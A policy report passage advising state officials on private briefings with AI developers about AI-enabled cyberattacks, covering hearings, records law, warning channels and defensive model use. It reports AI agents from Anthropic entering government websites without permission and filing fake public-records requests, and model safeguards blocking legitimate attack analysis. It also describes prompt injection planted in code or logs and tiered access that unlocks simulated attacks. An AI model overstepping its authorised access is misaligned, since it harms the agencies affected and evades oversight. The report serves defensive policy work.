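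Assemblymember Jeff Gonzalez asked what the legislature could do before the next attack. Lindsay described OpenAI's work against online scams, and Gonzalez clarified that he was asking what the company needed from him. Guru then suggested supporting organisations that can build simulated networks resembling California's most critical systems, where developers could test new models before release. That was probably the most useful idea of the session, because California would learn something about its own exposure.

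### New York City's hearing under oath

New York City's council questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath on 5 October. According to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026), the city called this the first hearing of its kind in the world, though California had held its own eight weeks earlier. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026) that Meta had agreed to come in September, but that the other three accepted only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, which are legal orders to appear.

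The council also heard from former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic weeks earlier, called the industry's approach "extremely reckless" and said he thought people were more likely than not to lose control of AI. Few officials have invited such witnesses to the same event as the companies they criticise.

The companies' answers were less satisfying. Menin asked who would be legally liable if a model caused death or serious financial harm, and complained that she did not get a direct reply. She also concluded that none of the four could put a number on the risk of a cataclysm, which may have been honest, since nobody can reliably calculate it. A question about New York's hospitals or water supply would have been easier to answer and more useful to the city, which has little power over the other issues. Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big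 sotto giuramento* pointed out that the council can investigate matters that concern the city and act within its own powers.

Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, often still called xAI, did not appear on 5 October despite a subpoena. It sent a representative by video on 16 October, after the council gave notice that it would ask a state court to compel the company. Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that a former employee, Devin Kim, contradicted the representative's account of the company's safety work. Much of that dispute concerned sexualised images, not cyberattacks, but the council would have found it harder to judge her testimony without Kim.

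### Why some things should stay private

A developer that has found a flaw in widely used software can't describe it at a public hearing before the patch is out. Developers also can't discuss an unreleased model or a weakness in its safeguards there, because attackers and competitors would be listening. Witnesses under oath, whose lawyers are checking what they say, also have good reason to say as little as possible.

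A private briefing also lets state officials discuss their own security weaknesses. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the California committees that, in a recent conversation, one state's chief information officer and homeland security adviser had admitted they could not patch even the big flaws they already knew about. No official would want to say that on a live stream with the state's name attached, but a developer needs to know it to give sensible advice.

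It is hard to establish whether companies say more in private than in public. The results of the Maryland dinner are not public, and people who attend successful briefings have little reason to publish what they heard. A false or evasive answer is also safer for a company in private, where no former employee or reporter will scrutinize it.

Officials can hold both private briefings and public hearings. Irwin said her committee was in regular contact with the developers and brought them in for briefings, and she still held a public hearing. Release dates, unpatched flaws and emergency contacts belong in the private meeting. Companies should explain past incidents and their positions on legislation in public. A public body can also take confidential evidence from insiders. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Menin invited current and former employees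 to come forward on the record or confidentially before the New York hearing.

### Setting up the meeting

Before inviting anyone, an official should write down the decision the briefing is meant to inform. A CISO might be deciding whether to pay for weekend patching next month, take an old benefits portal offline, or which system to have a contractor search first. If every plausible answer from the company would lead to the same action, an email is probably enough. Moore's planned agenda covered cyberattacks, jobs and economic growth, which is a lot to cover at one dinner and doesn't suggest a particular decision.

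The choice of host affects whom the company sends. A governor can get a chief executive on the phone and can order several agencies to act afterwards. But few governors know enough about computer security to notice a vague answer, and chief executives don't usually run the tests themselves. A CISO may get only an engineer or a salesperson, but can make much better use of what an engineer says. Most security briefings work best when the governor's office sends the invitation and the CISO sets the agenda and asks the questions.

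A state's emergency management office is the right host for a briefing about what happens during an attack, because it already works with counties, utilities and the police. California's Cybersecurity Integration Center is part of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). After the summer's accidents, its staff briefed the developers on what state law requires them to report, so information can usefully flow in both directions. Legislators should host when they are deciding what the law should require, and they can usually hold a public hearing.

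Officials should meet with each developer separately. Anthropic is unlikely to discuss an unreleased model in front of Microsoft, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave congressional staff separate briefings in the same month as Moore's dinner. Officials also can't count on rivals to correct each other. In California, Lindsay and Guru agreed about most things and praised each other's answers.

A private briefing should include someone able to contradict the company. At the California hearing, Guru described the July break-ins at water systems in Minnesota and other states as very ordinary attacks with no known use of AI. Nate Gleason, who runs the cyber and infrastructure programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, called what appear to be the same attacks a step up in sophistication. He cited an industry report that the attackers had used frontier models to scout control systems and plan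 damage. The two sat on different panels, so neither had to answer the other. A CISO deciding how seriously to take AI-assisted attacks on water plants would need to know which of them was right.

Gleason also pointed out something the developers had not mentioned, which was that safeguards on the leading American models blocked Hugging Face from analysing the attack data when it tried to investigate the break-in. It had to use a Chinese model that it could run itself. Any state that plans to rely on a commercial model during an emergency should ask whether the model's safeguards would block this kind of work.

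Suitable outsiders include researchers from a national laboratory or university, an engineer from a local utility, and former employees of the developer. They may need to sign a confidentiality agreement. The host should also find out what they sell. McClellan, for example, gave the committees useful advice, but he also recommended that states scan for exposed systems and named his company's product for doing it.

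The host should send questions at least a week ahead, partly so that the company brings people who can answer them. In California, two security specialists could not answer questions about liability. In New York, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff, while Anthropic sent the head of the team that attacks its own models to find weaknesses. A state that wants to ask about both software and law should request one person for each.

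A state employee should write up the meeting the same day, recording the date, the names of everyone present, the questions and answers, any refusals to answer, and any promises. Public-records law affects how much of this the state can keep confidential, so the host should get legal advice before the meeting. A person should check any automatic transcript. The automatic transcript from California attributes several of Lindsay's and Guru's answers to other people, which could cause problems if anyone later tried to hold the companies to them.

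Public hearings offer better models for keeping a record. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* provides the text, audio and supporting documents for all ten hours of the October hearing, at which 106 people spoke. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives each of the six panels at a January state senate hearing on AI its own chapter, so readers can compare what industry and labour representatives said. The host of a private briefing can't publish as open a record, but can usually publish the date, the guest list and the general subjects without helping an attacker.

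Before everyone leaves, the host should name one official to follow up on each promise and agree a deadline. In California, both companies offered to get back to the legislators on policy questions, but neither gave a date. In Maryland, the CISO would be a better choice than the state's new AI adviser, Michael Boyce, to follow up on a promise about security flaws. According to the Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Announces Senior AI Advisor for State of Maryland*, Boyce advises the governor, the technology secretary and the state's AI subcabinet. His main job, however, is the responsible use of AI.

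### Questions to send ahead

These questions suit a CISO preparing for a first meeting with a frontier developer. A legislator could use most of them too.

1. **What can your current and next models do against systems like ours?** Describe the types of software the state runs, but don't hand over a list of its weaknesses. Ask what the company tested, whether safeguards were on, and who checked the results. If it has never tested anything resembling a benefits system or a water plant, it should say so.
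2. **Who has access now?** Ask about the state's software suppliers in particular, since a supplier with early access can search its code before attackers do. The company may be unable to name customers, but the suppliers can answer for themselves.
3. **How much notice will we get before a wider release?** Ask for a number of days and for the name of the person who will send the warning. Check that the promise also covers a similar model under another name, as when Fable 5 followed Mythos Preview.
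4. **If your model finds a flaw in software we use, whom do you tell?** This was roughly Irwin's question. Ask separately about the software's maker, MS-ISAC and the state, because a general commitment to responsible disclosure could mean only the first.
5. **Whom do we call during an incident?** Get a name, a deputy and a telephone number that somebody answers at night. Give the company the same for the state, and have someone try both numbers within a week.
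6. **Have your models entered any government system here without permission?** Ask how far back the company looked and whether it included tests run by contractors. Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's accident led it to search its own logs.
7. **Which safeguards do you turn off, for whom, and when?** Lindsay's answer about weaker safeguards in testing shows that a description of the public product may not apply to every copy of the model.
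8. **What do you want from us?** The company may want a contract, a change to a bill or help in reaching local utilities. It's better to hear this early, as it may explain the rest of the conversation.
9. **What will you not tell us, and why?** Ask the company to separate what it doesn't know from what it is keeping back. A federal secret, a trade secret and an open investigation are different reasons, and the state may be able to get around some of them. Ask when the answer might change.

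The answer to the last question will often be the most useful part of the record. If a company refuses to discuss release dates, the CISO at least knows not to make plans that depend on a warning.

### When the company is also a supplier

The main objection to a meeting like Moore's is that a company briefing the state may also be selling to it, as Anthropic does in Maryland. The state introduced a chatbot based on Claude in June 2025 to help families with summer food benefits. After Amodei met Moore that summer, the company and the state announced a much wider partnership. Under it, staff in several agencies get Claude, an assistant will help residents apply for benefits, and caseworkers will use the model to check some of the roughly 150,000 documents they process by hand every month.

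The Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership* and Anthropic's own announcement use almost the same sentence to call Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive government work, citing the company's rigorous safety testing. A state that has put a supplier's safety claim into its own press release will find it harder to question that claim in a briefing. Neither announcement gives a price, and nothing in them suggests that Moore or Anthropic acted improperly. It is not public whether anyone from Anthropic attended the April dinner. Maryland and Anthropic have kept working together. The state's innovation team ran AI sessions for small businesses with the company in the summer of 2026, according to *Shaping the Future with Strategic Innovation*.

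Other states have the same problem. StateScoop reported that California agencies can use Anthropic's tools at half price. At the August hearing, both witnesses steered legislators towards their own products. When asked about sharing flaws, Lindsay went on to describe credits and access programmes. When Gonzalez asked how to protect Californians, one of Guru's two suggestions was that more organisations apply to Anthropic's programme for verified security teams. Both witnesses may have been right to recommend these services, but they had an interest in doing so.

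Buying from a developer does help in a briefing, because the state's staff learn what the model can do. Guru said that California's security operations centre had used Anthropic's public models to find 40 flaws. Staff with that experience are harder to mislead than officials who have only seen a demonstration.

States can reduce the conflict of interest without giving up the product or the briefing. The official who negotiates the contract should not run the meeting. The host should say at the start what the state buys from the company and when the contract comes up for renewal. The company can make any offers of credits or discounts on another day, to a different official. The state should also ask the same questions of a developer it buys nothing from and compare the answers.

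Moore, as host, may have political interests of his own. Axios noted in April that many people saw him as a possible presidential candidate in 2028 who could benefit from being known as a leader on AI, and that many Democrats wanted to win back technology executives who had supported Trump. Moore has said he is not running. Even so, a governor with national ambitions has reasons to choose guests for their fame rather than their usefulness, and to avoid a public quarrel with potential campaign donors.

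Political ambition is no reason to refuse a briefing, because it can also make a politician take a neglected problem seriously. A better test of a briefing is whether it changed anything for the people who defend the state's computers. The public can't tell whether Maryland's did. Publishing a short summary with the guest list and any follow-up steps would have helped Moore as much as anyone.

### Gift, lobbying and open-meeting rules

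Three kinds of law might apply to these conflicts, but they generally leave much of a private briefing uncovered. They also vary a good deal between states, so a host should ask the state's ethics lawyers before sending invitations.

Gift rules limit what officials may accept from companies that lobby the government or do business with it. They would matter if a developer paid for a state CISO's flight to San Francisco and hotel stay. They are less relevant to a dinner at the governor's mansion, where the official is the host. They usually don't cover free credits for a state agency, because the gift goes to the government rather than a person, but purchasing or donation rules may apply.

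Lobbying laws require companies to register the people they pay to influence officials and to report what they spend. Many of these laws cover lobbying of the governor's staff and agencies as well as the legislature, and some cover attempts to win contracts. An engineer who answers technical questions from a chief information security officer may not count as a lobbyist, while an executive who brings up a pending bill might. Lobbying filings seldom show what a company told officials about a model.

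Executives and governors also meet at political events. In December 2025, OpenAI and Meta sent lobbyists to the annual meeting of the Democratic Governors Association at a luxury resort in Phoenix. This became public because the news outlet Sludge obtained the list of attendees, which *Dem Governors Gathered With AI Lobbyists Ahead of Trump Preemption EO* (Moore and Shaw, 2025) describes.

Open-meeting laws generally apply to bodies with several members, such as city councils, county boards and state commissions. When enough members gather to discuss public business, they normally have to give notice and let the public attend, though many states allow closed sessions on security matters. A governor or CISO is a single official, so either can usually meet a developer privately without giving public notice. State legislatures often follow their own rules.

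A county board that wants to meet privately with OpenAI may therefore face stricter rules than the governor does, although the governor has far more to offer the company. A governor can still choose to be equally open, for instance by announcing the meeting in advance and publishing the guest list afterwards.

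## Protecting and passing on information

A state employee's notes on a private briefing are a government record, and a reporter or a rival company can ask for a copy. Developers know this, so they may hold back details. But the state can't keep the notes to itself, because the person who has to install a patch or disconnect a server often works for a county that had no one at the meeting. A warning about an unpatched flaw may therefore have to reach hundreds of people while staying out of public view for weeks.

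Details of software flaws are easier to protect legally than to pass on to local governments. The law shields them fairly well, at least while a 2015 federal act remains in force. But the main national channel for sharing them now charges for membership, and the developers' own exchange has no known state recipients.

### Public-records laws and confidentiality agreements

Every state has a public-records law that requires government agencies to release documents on request unless an exemption applies. A document isn't exempt just because it is stamped "confidential" or, in many states, because a company supplied it voluntarily. The federal Freedom of Information Act protects companies somewhat more. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court let federal agencies withhold commercial information that a business customarily and actually keeps private, at least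 if the government gave some assurance of privacy. State courts don't have to interpret their own laws the same way.

Most states exempt trade secrets and certain security records from public disclosure. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The release date or test results of an unreleased model could qualify. A flaw that the model found in another company's software fits that definition poorly, so the state would need a security exemption to withhold it. California's exemption covers records that would reveal weaknesses in a public agency's computer systems or make an attack on them more likely.

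A note that a model had found a security flaw in California's benefits portal would therefore be fairly safe from disclosure, but a note about the developer's plan to release its next model in March would be less so. The company could claim that the plan is a trade secret. The agency could also use the law's general exemption, but it would then have to show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

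Developers want more certainty than this. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the largest developers support. In his June testimony to a House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he asked for clear guidance on when sensitive information that companies volunteer to government agencies may become public.

A non-disclosure agreement helps, but a state can't use one to withhold records that its law makes public. California expressly forbids agencies to let another party control the disclosure of public records. A state can promise to limit who reads the information, to store it securely, and to tell the company promptly when somebody requests it, so the company has time to ask a court to block the release. An agreement also doesn't bind a court or a legislature with subpoena power. The state should refuse any clause that would stop it from warning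 a county about an attack.

Some governors have limited these agreements further. According to National Law Review's *Executive Order 22 Updates Guidance to Virginia Data Center Developers* (2026), Virginia's agencies may not sign or enforce an agreement that hides important facts about a proposed data centre, with exceptions such as national security. The ban, from September 2026, does not cover security briefings. But several frontier developers also build data centres, so a Virginia official should keep data centres and security in separate meetings and separate agreements.

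Officials can also avoid collecting information they don't need. A CISO needs the name of the affected product and the date of the patch to protect a server, but rarely needs a working exploit.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The most useful legal protection for a warning is a federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is often confused with the agency CISA because they share initials. As of early December 2026, the Act is in force only through 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

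Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Lawmakers revived it that November, let it lapse again for a few days at the end of January, and then renewed it retroactively through September 2026. A stopgap spending law set the current expiry date. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House put an extension through 2035 into its annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, has held up a long-term renewal over free-speech concerns.

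The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with federal, state and local governments and with one another. An indicator is information needed to describe a threat, such as a software flaw, a way of exploiting it, or the signs of an intruder. A defensive measure detects or blocks a threat. People can't sue a company for sharing either one properly. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) notes that the Act also exempts shared indicators and measures from state and local public-records and open-meetings laws. The exemption still applies when the state passes the information to a county.

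The Act also generally bars states from using a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activity, though they may draw on one when writing cybersecurity rules. This partly addresses a developer's fear that telling a state's CISO means telling its attorney general. The Act does not excuse the company's own conduct, so if a developer's model breaks into a hospital and the developer reports the method, the hospital can still sue over the break-in.

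Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) explains that these protections apply only to qualifying information shared as the statute requires. Among other requirements, the company must remove personal details unrelated to the threat. A release date or a general statement that the next model will be much better at hacking probably does not qualify as a threat indicator. The clause that preserves trade-secret protection and legal privilege refers to information given to the federal government, so a company sharing with a state has less assurance that it will keep them.

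A sensible approach is to write two records of a briefing. One would contain flaws, attack methods and fixes, with a note that the company shared them under the 2015 Act. The other would contain business plans and model forecasts, whose protection depends on state exemptions and any confidentiality agreement.

If the Act lapses on 11 December, information that companies shared before then will stay protected, but new warnings will not be. The lapse in autumn 2025 seems to have had a limited effect on actual sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Another lapse may matter more, because the Act now underpins Gold Eagle, the federal software-flaw clearinghouse created after the June executive order. Federal News Network reported that industry associations told House leaders in July that a lapse would put the whole programme at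 risk. The associations were lobbying for an extension, but they attributed the point about Gold Eagle to the administration.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security staff mostly decide whom to share a warning with by checking its label. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of five such labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the warning more widely has to ask the sender.

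| Label | Who may receive the warning | What a state CISO can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **TLP:RED** | Only the individuals the sender gave it to | Act on it personally, without telling even a deputy |
| **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Tell the state's own security staff |
| **TLP:AMBER** | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Also tell a county that gets security services from the state |
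| **TLP:GREEN** | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Send it to every county's security staff on a closed mailing list |
| **TLP:CLEAR** | Anyone | Publish it |

The difference between the two amber labels matters a lot to counties. "Clients" means organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, so a state that monitors a county's computers can normally pass an AMBER warning to that county. A neighbouring county that runs its own security may have to wait.

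The labels are a professional convention and have no effect on public-records law, so a RED label won't keep a document secret if no exemption covers it. Someone who ignores a label usually breaks no law, but may not receive future warnings.

### Channels between developers and local governments

States already have offices that share information about threats. About 80 fusion centres across the country bring together police, homeland security and emergency staff to share intelligence. Some states, such as California, also have a dedicated cyber centre. Staff at these offices know the local officials and can telephone them, so they are the best route for an urgent warning within a state. They still depend on counties to keep contact details up to date.

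MS-ISAC can reach local governments in every state, but now that it charges for membership, a state can no longer assume that all its counties belong. A CISO should find out which counties have left and contact them separately. It is also unclear what MS-ISAC gets from developers, because neither company answered that question at California's August hearing.

In August 2026, the National Governors Association brought together governors' cybersecurity advisers from more than 40 states and territories for two days with CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, and private-sector experts. They discussed AI, ransomware against poorly funded institutions, and foreign governments planting access in critical infrastructure for later use. The association's *NGA Convenes Governors’ Cybersecurity Advisors Annual Institute to Shape Cyber Defense* (2026) names no AI developer among the participants. The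 association also runs a standing network for these advisers and state CISOs, with periodic calls and webinars. The network is a good place for states to compare what developers have told them, but periodic calls are too slow for flaws that need immediate action.

NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, has publicly worked on the subject mainly through surveys and lobbying. There is no public sign that it relays developers' warnings, but it could help its members agree on a common set of questions or ask developers for a single contact for all the states.

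The developers have a better channel among themselves. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. Meserole told Congress that many developers also have separate channels to the federal government, including CAISI. He named no state that receives information shared under the agreement, and no other public evidence shows that any state does. A member company could choose to tell a state what it knows through its own contacts.

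Meserole argued that policymakers should strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones, since trusted relationships take time. That makes sense for companies and federal agencies, which already have such relationships, but most states don't have one with a developer. He also warned that local governments with weak defences will become more attractive targets as attacks get cheaper to automate, so those most exposed are also the least connected to the information exchange. As a modest improvement, members could send MS-ISAC relevant warnings with trade secrets removed. State CISOs could ask each of the six companies to do this.

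### California's bulletin on Claude Mythos

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES, issued the six-page bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) on 28 April, three weeks after Anthropic announced the model. The bulletin is a good example of what a state can tell its agencies from public sources. It cites Anthropic's published documents, the security companies Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks, and Reuters, and contains nothing that clearly came from a private briefing.

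The centre told recipients about the model's restricted release and its hacking ability, and warned that agencies might therefore have less time to patch. It also passed on a report that three people had gained unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic said it had revoked the access and found no other problems of this kind.

Nearly everything the centre reported about the model's abilities was Anthropic's own claim. The centre often signalled this with phrases such as "Anthropic reports", but not always. Its summary attributes the claim of "a major jump in cyber capability" to the company, but a later page states it as fact. Palo Alto Networks added little independent support on this point, because the centre cited the firm for Anthropic's own description of the model. Mandiant's warning that a model this capable threatened every system it could reach was an outside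 judgement, but not a test of the model. The report of unauthorised access came from the press.

The centre also wrongly dated the preview to 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced it. Its statement that attackers were increasingly using "advanced AI models, like Claude Mythos" could lead a hurried reader to think criminals already had Mythos, but the evidence in the bulletin showed only that some unauthorised people had gained access.

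The document was labelled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone could share it, and Cal OES put it on its website. But every page carries a standard warning not to release it to the public or the media without the centre's approval. One sentence in the warning exempts TLP:CLEAR documents from handling restrictions, but the next seems to contradict this. A careful county clerk might well have decided not to forward the document. The centre should remove the warning from documents it wants people to share.

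It sorted its advice by urgency:

- Agencies should immediately require a second proof of identity at login, change default passwords, secure administrators' accounts and remote access, and take administrative pages off the open internet where possible. They should also confirm how staff report incidents and make sure the right people receive the centre's alerts.
- Within 30 to 90 days, they should patch critical flaws faster and divide their networks so that an intruder can't move around freely. They should also check which outside services they depend on and improve their lists of equipment and software components.
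- In the longer term, they should improve detection, build or buy the ability to find and fix flaws continuously, and help organisations with few resources.

This advice is sound, but most of it would have been sound in 2020 too. The centre named no particular flaw, patch or affected product, and gave no date for the model's wider release. The list could help an agency that had neglected its passwords, but an agency already taking these steps learned mainly that it should take them faster, and not where to start. The request to sign up for alerts was probably the most useful item for future warnings, because a more specific warning would have to go out through the same alerts.

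### Virginia's executive directive

Virginia has tried to establish routine contact with developers. On 23 October 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger signed Executive Directive 6, which orders the secretary of public safety and homeland security to develop a statewide plan to prevent and respond to cyberattacks and to strengthen critical infrastructure. The directive also creates a Cyber Consortium to coordinate public safety leaders, emergency managers, state agencies, universities and private companies, according to the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026).

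The secretary and the state's AI Task Force must hold regular briefings with leading AI companies, researchers and regulators. They must also work with universities and other states on cyber preparedness and on the risks of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build more capable AI. That subject also appears in the directive's title, as listed in the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions*.

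Anthropic's disclosure earlier in October that its AI agents had taken unintended actions on local, state and federal websites partly explained the urgency. In Virginia, the agents submitted fake public-records requests through a Department of Education site. Spanberger said the state understood that no sensitive information had been accessed. Virginia could use its first briefing with Anthropic to ask when the company found these actions and how soon it told the affected agencies.

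Potomac Local's *Virginia orders plans to address artificial intelligence cyber threats* (2026) reports that the directive sets no spending amount or completion date. The Task Force must send an independent team to review privacy and security weaknesses across connected state data systems. The directive binds the governor's agencies, not developers, who can still decline a briefing or say little at one.

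Still, Virginia has given named offices the job of meeting developers repeatedly, which is better than relying on a governor to invite the right people. Passing on what those offices learn will be harder. The state's IT agency serves 65 state agencies and 55,000 executive-branch employees, WHRO (2026) reported, and attackers disrupted school systems and universities in Virginia earlier in the year. The consortium will need a current contact for each school district and county, many of which run their own computers.

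Regional meetings in spring 2026 brought together hundreds of emergency officials and first responders to find gaps in information sharing, according to StateScoop's *Virginia launches statewide emergency readiness framework*. Spanberger used the meetings to design a broader emergency framework in August, and the October directive builds on that framework.

### How warnings fail

Most public warnings about frontier AI are too general to change what a county technician does that week. In June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told organisations to cut unnecessary connections, patch faster, deal with old systems, control access and rehearse for incidents. Although those agencies have access to secret intelligence, their published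 advice was much the same as California's in April. Such a statement can help a CISO argue for money, but a technician needs the affected product's name and version, a way to check for it, something to do until the patch arrives, and the patch's expected date. If a developer can't share all of that, the state should at least press for the type of software and the expected patch date.

A detailed warning can fail if too few people are allowed to see it. Suppose a developer tells a state CISO, under TLP:RED, about a flaw in a remote-access product that 40 counties use. The CISO then can't tell anyone who could fix it. This is much easier to settle before the conversation, by asking what the state may tell counties and under which TLP label. Intelligence agencies often divide a report with a "tear line", putting the sensitive details above it and a version that recipients can pass on below it.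 In this example, the shareable version might contain only instructions for counties to disconnect the product by Friday and expect a patch on the 14th.

Even an instruction to disconnect a product can help an attacker, who will know where to look for a flaw if 40 counties suddenly disconnect the same one. People who find flaws usually give the software's maker time to prepare a patch before they publish, often up to 90 days, and one forwarded email can reveal the flaw before the patch is ready. Public-records requests are a smaller danger because they are slow. A California agency normally has ten days to decide whether it must release a record and can often take another 14, by which time the patch may be out. Counties that have not installed the patch would still be at risk, so the agency should check whether they have before it releases the details.

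Telling more people about a security flaw protects more systems but makes a leak more likely. The state should decide whom to tell mainly by whether attackers are already using the flaw. If they are, secrecy protects very little, and the state should warn everyone at once, by telephone if necessary. If they are not and a patch is a few days away, it should give the details only to people who can quietly reduce the danger in the meantime. A county with one part-time technician may be unable to do anything before the patch arrives, but the state can still tell it which day to have the technician at work.

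## Using developers' models to defend state systems

Project Glasswing helps states mainly through patches to commercial software. A state that wants its custom-built systems searched for flaws has to arrange the search itself. Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered state and local governments credits, discounts and training to run these searches with their models.

A state should usually accept a developer's offer to use its models to find security flaws in state systems. The models find real flaws, and few states could otherwise afford the search. But a team that can fix only ten flaws a week gains much less than it might expect from a model that reports sixty. The state may also later have to question or sue the company that supplies the model.

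### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Anthropic launched a programme for state, local, tribal and territorial (SLTT) governments on 11 June 2026. According to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, the company committed up to $15 million in credits for using Claude. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, and there may be extra places for large local bodies that run power, water, transit or ports. Participants join a group of governments and get weekly training and support from Anthropic's technical staff. California and Texas were early members.

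StateScoop listed the products the credits pay for, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Security and Claude Code, all publicly available. It also reported Anthropic's statement that the programme was separate from Glasswing, which provided Mythos Preview. The headline of GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026), published the day before the launch, therefore appears to be wrong. The difference mattered almost immediately, because on 12 June the federal government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but its order did not cover Opus 4.8.

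The $15 million in credits would cover 150 full awards of $100,000 each. The Census Bureau counted about 90,800 local governments in 2022, including school districts and special districts such as water authorities, so about one in 600 could receive a full award, or about one in 260 if only counties, cities and towns applied. GovTech also reported a cap of 100 members on the first group, which could use $10 million of the credits. The programme can help some governments and produce lessons for others, but it can't replace the federal grants that expired.

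OpenAI's offer is much bigger. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion worldwide in subsidised access, training and support, which it aimed for recipients to use within six months. State and local governments share this with water and electricity companies, regional banks, non-profits and others, and OpenAI did not say how much each group would get. A week later, it offered every level of American government half-price use of its models until the end of 2028 (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026).

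OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their models' most dangerous security abilities to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked, because a request to prove that a flaw works looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. By April, OpenAI had a tiered scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). In May, it offered defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, Jenkins reported. OpenAI now has two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

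| Access | What a state can do with it | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude, public models** | Search its own code for flaws, patch known ones, sort security alerts | Buy it or use credits |
| **Anthropic Defense Access** | Investigate incidents, analyse malicious software, confirm flaws | Apply; Anthropic aims to answer within days |
| **Anthropic Red Team Access** | Simulate attacks on systems it has authority to test | Apply; review may take weeks |
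| **Anthropic Specialized Access** | Test high-risk systems, including government administrative networks | Apply; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |
| **OpenAI Daybreak Blue** | Do common defensive work with OpenAI's main models | Open to every verified government body, at half price |
| **OpenAI Daybreak Red** | Use specialised models to research flaws, prove exploits and simulate attacks | Request it; full price |

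The tiers make a large practical difference. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multistage attacks, five times each. Without verified access, the company's filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access the model completed 4, and with Red Team Access it completed 34. A state that only wants its code reviewed doesn't need Red Team Access, but one that wants to rehearse an attack on its own network does. Specialized Access also depends on a federal review, which could be awkward for a state in a dispute with the federal government.

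### From choosing a system to testing the fix

A good first system to scan is one that would hurt many people if it failed, that the state has the source code for, and that someone still knows how to change. Old systems often don't meet the last two criteria. The contractor may own the code or the contract may forbid showing it to another company, and the programmer who understood it may have retired. Teams are then tempted to scan whatever is easiest to upload instead. Agencies should use free services before spending credits. WaTech, Washington State's technology agency, refers agencies to CISA, which scans internet-facing systems for free and sends weekly reports on the weaknesses it finds.

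The team then needs written permission from the system's owner and host. The permission should list the machines, the dates, what the model may try, and who can stop the test. State networks connect to those of counties, courts and suppliers, so a test that crosses one of these connections could break computer-crime laws. Instructions to the model are not enough to prevent this, as Anthropic's test accidents showed. For a first project, the team should put a copy of the code on a machine that can reach only the developer's service.

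Source code often contains passwords, and test files sometimes contain real residents' records, so the team should remove both before uploading anything. Anthropic generally retains data from its verification programme, but it promised an option for autumn 2026 that would let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Without such an option, the model's findings, which amount to a list of ways into the state's systems, may stay on the developer's servers for weeks, so the state should ask who can read them there. It can also ask for evidence that the product is secure. For example, Anthropic offers a summary of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) on its government desktop software under a non-disclosure agreement, according to its *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government*.

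The model scans the code for mistakes an attacker could use and, if its access level allows, writes a test to demonstrate them. A filter may interrupt the scan if the work starts to resemble an attack, so it's worth trying a small sample before booking staff for a week. The code or logs may also contain text that an attacker planted to manipulate the model. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes attacks of this kind that made a defensive system reveal private information and even turned it against its owner. The model therefore shouldn't have administrators' passwords or the power to change live systems. A scan that finds nothing doesn't prove the code is safe, because the model may have missed something or skipped part of it.

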